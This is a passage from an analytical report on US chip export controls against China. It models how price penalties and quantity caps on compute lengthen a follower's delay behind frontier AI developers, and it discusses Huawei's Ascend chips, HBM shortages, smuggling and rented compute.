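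The leader may also gain an advantage from its own models, because it can run more copies of the best AI systems to speed up its research. Epoch AI expects this advantage to become important within a few years. If the leader's methods improved fourfold a year and the follower's threefold, with compute growing fivefold for both, the follower's lag would grow by a little over a month each year.

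## How chip export controls change the cost of catching up

Most of the followers closest to the frontier are Chinese, and since October 2022 the United States has limited which chips they can buy. The delay formula in the previous section assumes that a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget also gets a tenth of the leader's compute. Export controls can leave it with less than that, either by raising the price of each FLOP or by limiting the number of chips it can get. A follower can make up for higher prices by spending more, but not for a limit on the number of chips.

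### Which chips need a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, runs the controls. A company that wants to send a covered chip to China has to ask BIS for a licence. BIS rates chips by total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The first rule, from October 2022, covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept the H100's computing speed but had slower connections to other chips.

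A revision in October 2023 dropped the test of connection speed. Any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more needed a licence, as did chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance per square millimetre of silicon was high enough. The new rule covered the H800, and Nvidia designed a much slower chip for China, the H20.

Leela Zero and KataGo's 19-day run both predate these rules, but their hardware would not have needed a licence anyway. KataGo's V100s perform 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second and exchange data at 300 gigabytes per second, according to *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). Their TPP is therefore 2,000, which is below the 2022 limit. It is above 1,600, so whether the 2023 rule requires a licence depends on the chip's density. A V100 has about 815 square millimetres of silicon, which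 gives it 2.5 TPP per square millimetre. A chip with its TPP needs a licence only if that density is 3.2 or higher. The gaming card on which Pascutto timed AlphaGo Zero's network has a TPP of about 360.

### Three years of reversals

In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes this rule and others on advanced computing and chipmaking equipment from the weeks around the change of administration.

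The most ambitious of these controls, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, never took effect. It would have required licences worldwide and capped the total computing power that many countries could import. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) gives the cap as 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, which BIS could have doubled for governments that agreed to protect the chips. According to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), the Trump administration told officials in May 2025 not to enforce the rule.

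Policy on individual chips changed just as quickly. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for the H20, and this froze Chinese orders. In July Nvidia announced it would get those licences, after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied President Trump in person. Later that year, after a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, which has the same peak speed as the H100 and more memory.

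BIS put this into practice in January 2026, when it began considering each application for such a licence separately. Until then it had in effect presumed refusal. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the conditions, which include independent testing in the United States and proof that the sale would not reduce supply to American customers. The United States also charges a 25 per cent tariff, because the chips have to pass through the country on their way from the factory in Taiwan.

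The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies asked for permission to send 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS approved more than 879,000. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could each buy 75,000 from Nvidia. But the records describe these chips as approved but not as shipped, and in July 2026 a senior Commerce official told Congress that exports of H200s had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

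Sales then picked up for one quarter. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the three months to 25 October 2026, but said in November that it had stopped shipping them and had no plans to resume. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several big Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. At $30,000 per chip, 600,000 H200s would cost $18 billion, far more than the $2.4 billion in sales, so either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sales or the 600,000 figure is too high.

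The latest rule concerns chips that Chinese companies use outside China, for example by renting Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre and training a model on them over the internet. Since 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required a licence to supply covered chips to any data centre, anywhere, that gives such companies a significant amount of compute. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) gives the limit as a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H100s, in one data centre or several linked ones. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

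The rule does not cover systems that recommend products or videos, so ByteDance can still rent chips for TikTok's recommendations. It requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. It also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

Congress may soon tighten export controls further. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that leaders of both houses have agreed to add three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. One would ban sales to China of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. A separate rule would extend restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026)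 delays it until 10 January 2027.

### Paying more for each FLOP

Suppose that computation costs the follower k times as much as it costs the leader. A follower with a fraction f of the leader's budget then gets only f/k of its compute, and the delay becomes:

d = ln(k/f) / ln(G)

G is the yearly growth in the leader's effective compute, about 15-fold. Multiplying the follower's price of compute by k adds ln(k)/ln(G) years to the time needed to catch up, whatever the follower's budget. Doubling the price adds about three months, and a fivefold price adds about seven. The 25 per cent tariff on H200s would add one month if Nvidia passed on all of it.

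k has grown for developers that have to use Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. The table compares what a dollar buys from each company.

| Chips | Arithmetic | k | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B and H100 (2022) | 16-bit | 1.0 | None |
| Ascend 910C and B200 (2024) | 16-bit | 2.2 | 3.5 months |
| Ascend 950DT and B300 (2026) | 16-bit | 2.5 | 4.1 months |
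| Ascend 950DT and B300 (2026) | 4-bit | 3.4 | 5.4 months |

The first two rows use Blablová and Rahman's figures. The 4-bit comparison comes from Epoch AI, which assumes that the B300 costs $40,000 and the 950DT $20,000, although Huawei has not announced a price for the 950DT. The 16-bit row also relies on the assumption that the 950DT, like Nvidia's H100, is half as fast at 16 bits as at 8. That row is probably the better guide to training, since developers mostly train in 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic.

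These delays are all modest, and a follower can avoid them by spending more. A company that has to pay 2.5 times as much per FLOP can match an unrestricted competitor by spending 2.5 times as much. Its government may pay part of the cost. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, gets working chips less than half the time on its 7-nanometre process, compared with 90 per cent at Taiwan's TSMC, and Blablová and Rahman write that Chinese production needs state support to cover the cost.

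### When money cannot buy more chips

A cap on quantity works differently. If a follower can get only a certain number of chips, a larger budget does not help, and its share of the leader's compute shrinks as the leader expands. Let the leader's compute grow g-fold a year and the follower's supply q-fold. After t years, the follower's share has changed from f to f × (q/g)^t, so:

d = (ln(1/f) + t × ln(g/q)) / ln(G)

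The delay now depends on time. With g at 5 and G at 15, it grows as follows:

| Yearly growth in the follower's supply (q) | Delay added every year |
|---|---|
| None (1) | 7.1 months |
| 2-fold | 4.1 months |
| 3-fold | 2.3 months |
| 5-fold | None |

If a follower's chip supply stays constant, each year adds as much delay as a one-time fivefold increase in price. Such a follower, starting ten months behind, would be more than two and a half years behind after three years.

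A cap also has no effect on projects that fit under it. KataGo's 19-day run took 513 GPU-days on fewer than 30 chips, so a cap of thousands of chips would not have changed its cost. The cap matters more as runs get larger. With 75,000 H200s, the number BIS approved for each of the biggest buyers, a run the size of Grok 4's would take 223 days at 35 per cent utilisation.

Few companies could devote all their chips to one run for that long, because they also need them for research and for serving customers. A company with plenty of money but too few chips has to choose between a larger final run and the experiments that would make it worthwhile. A leading company faces the same tradeoff but can ease it by buying more chips.

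### Slower memory, slower links and weaker software

Many Chinese chips are slower in practice than their peak speed suggests, because a processor can calculate only as fast as its data arrives. Huawei's 910C reads 3.2 terabytes per second from memory, while Nvidia's B200 reads 8. One version of Huawei's 2026 chip, the 950PR, reads only 1.6, probably because Huawei could not get enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and used cheaper memory.

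The chips also have to exchange data. Blablová and Rahman report that Huawei's custom links have less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's. Huawei compensates by connecting 384 chips in one fast network, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and planned to connect 8,192 by the end of 2026. At that size, chips far apart have to share links with many others, so the system works well only if the software keeps most of the traffic between nearby chips. Epoch AI considers large systems the area where Huawei competes best, but Huawei has not published the measurements that would show how well these systems work.

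Software is another problem. Nvidia's CUDA, the software that developers use to program its chips, dates from 2007. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is more than a decade younger, and developers complain of crashes and poor documentation. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

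All three weaknesses reduce utilisation, so they raise the price per useful FLOP. If a follower reaches 20 per cent on Ascend chips where the leader reaches 35 per cent, a k of 2.5 becomes:

2.5 × 35 / 20 ≈ 4.4

That raises the added delay from 4.1 months to 6.5. The 20 per cent is only an illustration, since measurements of Ascend chips are scarce. In tests by DeepSeek, the 910C reached about 60 per cent of an H100's performance. Blablová and Rahman take this as 60 per cent of the H100's peak, which would mean the 910C reached 80 per cent of its own. But H100s reach only 70 to 75 per cent of their peak in such tests, so if DeepSeek compared the two chips' measured speeds, the 910C reached less than 60 per cent of its peak.

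The penalty also varies between stages of training. Generating text depends more on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic, and by Epoch AI's estimate a dollar buys the same bandwidth from the 950DT as from the B300. The penalty for switching to Huawei's chips could therefore be smaller for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its own data, than for pretraining. But the 950DT needs HBM, which is Huawei's scarcest component.

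### Huawei's site at Horinger

Huawei began clearing land for a data centre near Hohhot, in Inner Mongolia, in October 2023, and the first building opened in June 2025. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates from satellite images and company announcements that by August 2026 the site had Ascend chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s, used 170 megawatts and had cost $6.4 billion.

That is about $79,000 per H100-equivalent. The site Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle cost $35 billion for about 700,000 H100-equivalents, or $50,000 each. The ratio of the two unit costs gives a k of 1.6, which adds only about two months.

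However, the $79,000 is not independent evidence of Huawei's prices. Epoch AI's cost for Horinger is about $38 million per megawatt at every stage of construction, so it is probably based on the site's power use rather than on what Huawei pays for chips. If so, the higher cost per H100-equivalent mostly reflects the extra electricity Ascend chips need for the same work. By the same method, the next large building would cost about $5.1 billion for 37,000 H100-equivalents, or $138,000 each. If the method is right, Ascend 950 chips could make computation at Horinger more expensive.

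The difference in size matters much more than the difference in price. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the estimate for Grok 4, would occupy the whole of Horinger for:

5 × 10²⁶ / (81,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 86,400) ≈ 206 days

New Carlisle could do it in 24 days. At 20 per cent utilisation Horinger would need almost a year, and by then frontier models would have improved. Even at 35 per cent, Horinger would need 450 days in total if experiments were added at Cottier and colleagues' median multiple of 2.2.

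The table gives the same calculation for several runs. The last column assumes 760 H100s, the most that a data centre can now provide to a Chinese company without a licence. The times cover only the arithmetic. In practice, KataGo's run is too small to divide among 81,000 chips.

| Run | FLOP | All of Horinger | Rented compute at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 19 days | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 1 minute | 1.7 hours |
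| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 3.3 × 10²³ | 3.3 hours | 15 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 33 hours | 146 days |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 4 days | 1.2 years |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 206 days | 60 years |
| Hypothetical frontier run | 10²⁷ | 1.1 years | 120 years |

The training runs that Chinese followers have published so far are small enough to do at a site like Horinger. DeepSeek could have pretrained V4-Pro there in less than a week if the software had worked as well as Nvidia's. A cap at this level would matter mainly to a Chinese developer that wanted to train at the scale of Grok 4.

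### How many chips China can make

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, almost twice as many as in 2025. Together, these chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's estimated production that year is equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or at most 6 per cent allowing for the uncertainty in both estimates.

Even 880,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run the size of Grok 4's in 19 days, so China's total output is large enough for such a run. But dozens of Chinese developers compete for the chips and use many of them to serve customers. If ten companies shared Huawei's 2026 output equally, each would need 190 days.

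HBM limits production more than anything else at the moment. Before the controls of December 2024 took effect, Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects them to use up the last of it in 2026. Its estimate for that year shows how little of Huawei's production can rely on Chinese HBM:

| Memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
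|---|---|
| Slower memory that Chinese factories can supply | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could produce the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2028, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as China's memory makers can provide to Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much computation from each gigabyte, so its output is nearly 200 times what Huawei could produce with that memory. By 2028, Nvidia's advantage in memory would shrink to 11 times, but its advantage in computation per gigabyte would grow to 9 times because its chips improve faster, so its output would still be about 100 times Huawei's.

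Domestic HBM would still let Huawei's output grow almost threefold a year from 2026 to 2028. If a follower's supply grew at that rate, its delay would lengthen by two to three months each year, according to the formula. This estimate ignores chips the follower already owns or can import.

China's chipmakers are still expanding. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, they have 18 times as much capacity for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as at the end of 2026, and Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. Nvidia would make about seven times as many as Huawei even if it stopped growing in 2028.

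### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese developers have always had access to foreign chips as well as Chinese ones. Nvidia legally delivered about a million GPUs to China in 2024, mostly less powerful chips, while Huawei made 200,000 of its 910Bs. Blablová and Rahman write that smugglers probably also brought in tens of thousands of high-performance Nvidia chips.

The amounts could be larger than that. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that the Chinese company Megaspeed made deals with Nvidia worth $12 billion, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. At $40,000 per chip, $12 billion would buy 300,000. A tenth of those would be about as many as the earlier estimate for smuggling in a whole year, but nobody has established what share reached China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee also says Nvidia asked to use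 possible smuggling fronts to help with its licensed sales.

Huawei got around the controls by ordering through other companies. TSMC made more than two million 910B processor dies (pieces of silicon) for companies that turned out to be acting for Huawei. Smuggled HBM would also help, but Epoch AI doubts it could be enough. If Huawei spent over $40 billion to smuggle ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories could provide, its output would still be only 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

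Renting is harder to measure because no chips cross a border. BTW Media's *US closes offshore AI chip loophole* describes an earlier US clarification that restrictions depend on which company controls the buyer. The clarification was aimed at Chinese firms' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, and it did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips owned by others. The November rule is meant to close that gap. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule brings remote access into line with the limits on physical shipments.

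How much the rule will reduce Chinese training depends on how many licences BIS grants. BIS will decide on each application separately, as it does with H200s, and could approve most of them. A data centre also has to know who its customers are and who owns them. A developer might get around the limit by renting 760 H100s in each of several data centres and training with methods such as DiLoCo, which need little communication. But the rule adds together data centres that work as a unified whole through digital links, and data centres sharing a training run might well meet that description.

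### Has the shortage held Chinese developers back?

The case for the controls depends on the growth of training compute. If each generation of frontier models needs several times as much computation as the last, a country that cannot make or import enough chips will fall further behind each year, however good its researchers are. Blablová and Rahman expect China to be at a substantial disadvantage for at least the rest of the decade.

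The design of Huawei's chips suggests the controls have had an effect. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and many of them came from TSMC. For the 950, Huawei has to rely mostly on SMIC, and it reduced the dies to about 400 square millimetres, probably because too many large ones would have had defects. If the 950DT does run 16-bit arithmetic at half speed, it is slower than the 910C at that precision. US controls also keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, out of China. Epoch AI therefore expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

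Chinese developers used Western hardware to train more than 90 per cent of the 130 notable language models they released from 2017 to 2024. The first model reportedly trained only on Chinese chips, iFLYTEK's Spark 3.5, appeared in January 2024. ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei's chips to run models and keep their Nvidia chips for training. Epoch AI reports that in 2026 Chinese laboratories use more domestic chips than before but still choose Nvidia's when they can get them.

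But the delay has not grown as it would have under a strict cap. If China's supply had stayed constant since October 2022, the gap would have grown by more than two years by the end of 2026, according to the formula. The best Chinese models were seven months behind on average from 2023 to 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind at its release in November 2026.

The most important explanation is probably that there has been no strict cap. Nvidia could sell the H800 until late 2023 and the H20 for most of the time after that, and Chinese companies could rent better chips abroad until November 2026. They had also stockpiled memory, which is only now running out. Followers can also save compute by training on a leader's outputs. Finally, Grok 4 was still the largest known training run in 2026, so compute in known final runs at the frontier has recently grown less than fivefold a year.

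This makes the past gap a poor test of whether a stricter cap would work. The gap is good evidence that the actual controls have not kept Chinese developers far from the frontier, but we can't infer from it how close they would be with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips. With more chips, Moonshot, for example, might have taken the lead.

The 600,000 H200s reportedly in Hong Kong could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in 28 days. The Chinese government had not let them into mainland China, because it wants to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. In late 2026, the limit on H200s therefore came at least partly from Beijing rather than Washington.

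### Do the controls help China's chip industry?

Critics argue that scarcity makes followers more efficient and gives China's chipmakers customers they would not otherwise have. If so, restrictions would briefly delay competitors but make them stronger later. Huang has often made similar arguments. In 2025 he said that China was "right behind us" and that exports were necessary for American leadership, though he also warned that Nvidia stood to lose $5.5 billion.

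DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained on H800s, is the best-known example of efficiency under restrictions. An s-fold efficiency gain reduces the follower's penalty from k to k/s, so a 2.5-fold gain would cancel the 950DT's price disadvantage.

DeepSeek publishes its methods, so American developers can get the same efficiency gain. No one can tell how much of DeepSeek's efficiency came from the export controls, since a company with a small budget has reasons to save computation even without them.

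The effect on China's chipmakers is easier to see. Huang put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at 50 per cent in May 2025, down from about 90 per cent before the controls. Epoch AI says the change could sustain itself. As more developers use Ascend chips, they find faults in the chips and in CANN, and Huawei's fixes attract more developers. Chinese laboratories may also be more willing than American ones to tell a chipmaker how their models work. Epoch AI thinks this process has barely begun.

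On some measures, Chinese chips have been catching up. Between 2017 and 2025 their memory bandwidth grew by 24 per cent a year, compared with 13 per cent for other chips, and the gap in 16-bit speed narrowed from about tenfold in 2018 to threefold in 2025. But most of that progress relied on foreign factories and memory. Epoch AI puts the gap in 4-bit speed at about sevenfold in 2026 and expects it to widen to 17.5-fold in 2027.

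China would have supported its chip industry even without the controls. In a 2017 plan, five years before the first rule, its government named hardware as one of the country's weak points in AI. When the United States allowed H200 sales, Beijing restricted the imports. Lifting the controls might therefore not win back most of the market for Nvidia, although private companies would probably buy more American chips if both governments let them. China still objects to the controls, and its government called the bills now before Congress a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

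### What chip controls cannot stop

Another objection is that controls on training chips cannot keep the abilities of open-weight models within one country. The AI Diffusion Rule had added model weights to the list of controlled items, but BIS removed that entry in November 2026. Most of the strongest open-weight models now come from China, so the chip controls affect their spread only if they prevent Chinese developers from training them.

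Chips still matter when a country can download a model, because serving it to millions of users can take more chips than training it did. A downloaded model is also no better than the best one released. A country that wants to reach a new level of capability first, or to keep a model's abilities to itself, has to train its own.

BIS wants to prevent companies in China and other embargoed countries from training advanced models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks. Limiting hardware is a poor way to keep a follower from reaching any fixed level of ability for long, because better methods keep reducing the computation required. Pretraining a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 760 rented H100s would take about 430 days. If methods improve threefold a year, a developer with the same hardware could reach the same level in about 140 days by starting a year later, or in about 48 days by starting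 two years later. Over the same two years, the computation in a frontier run would increase 25-fold if it grew fivefold a year.
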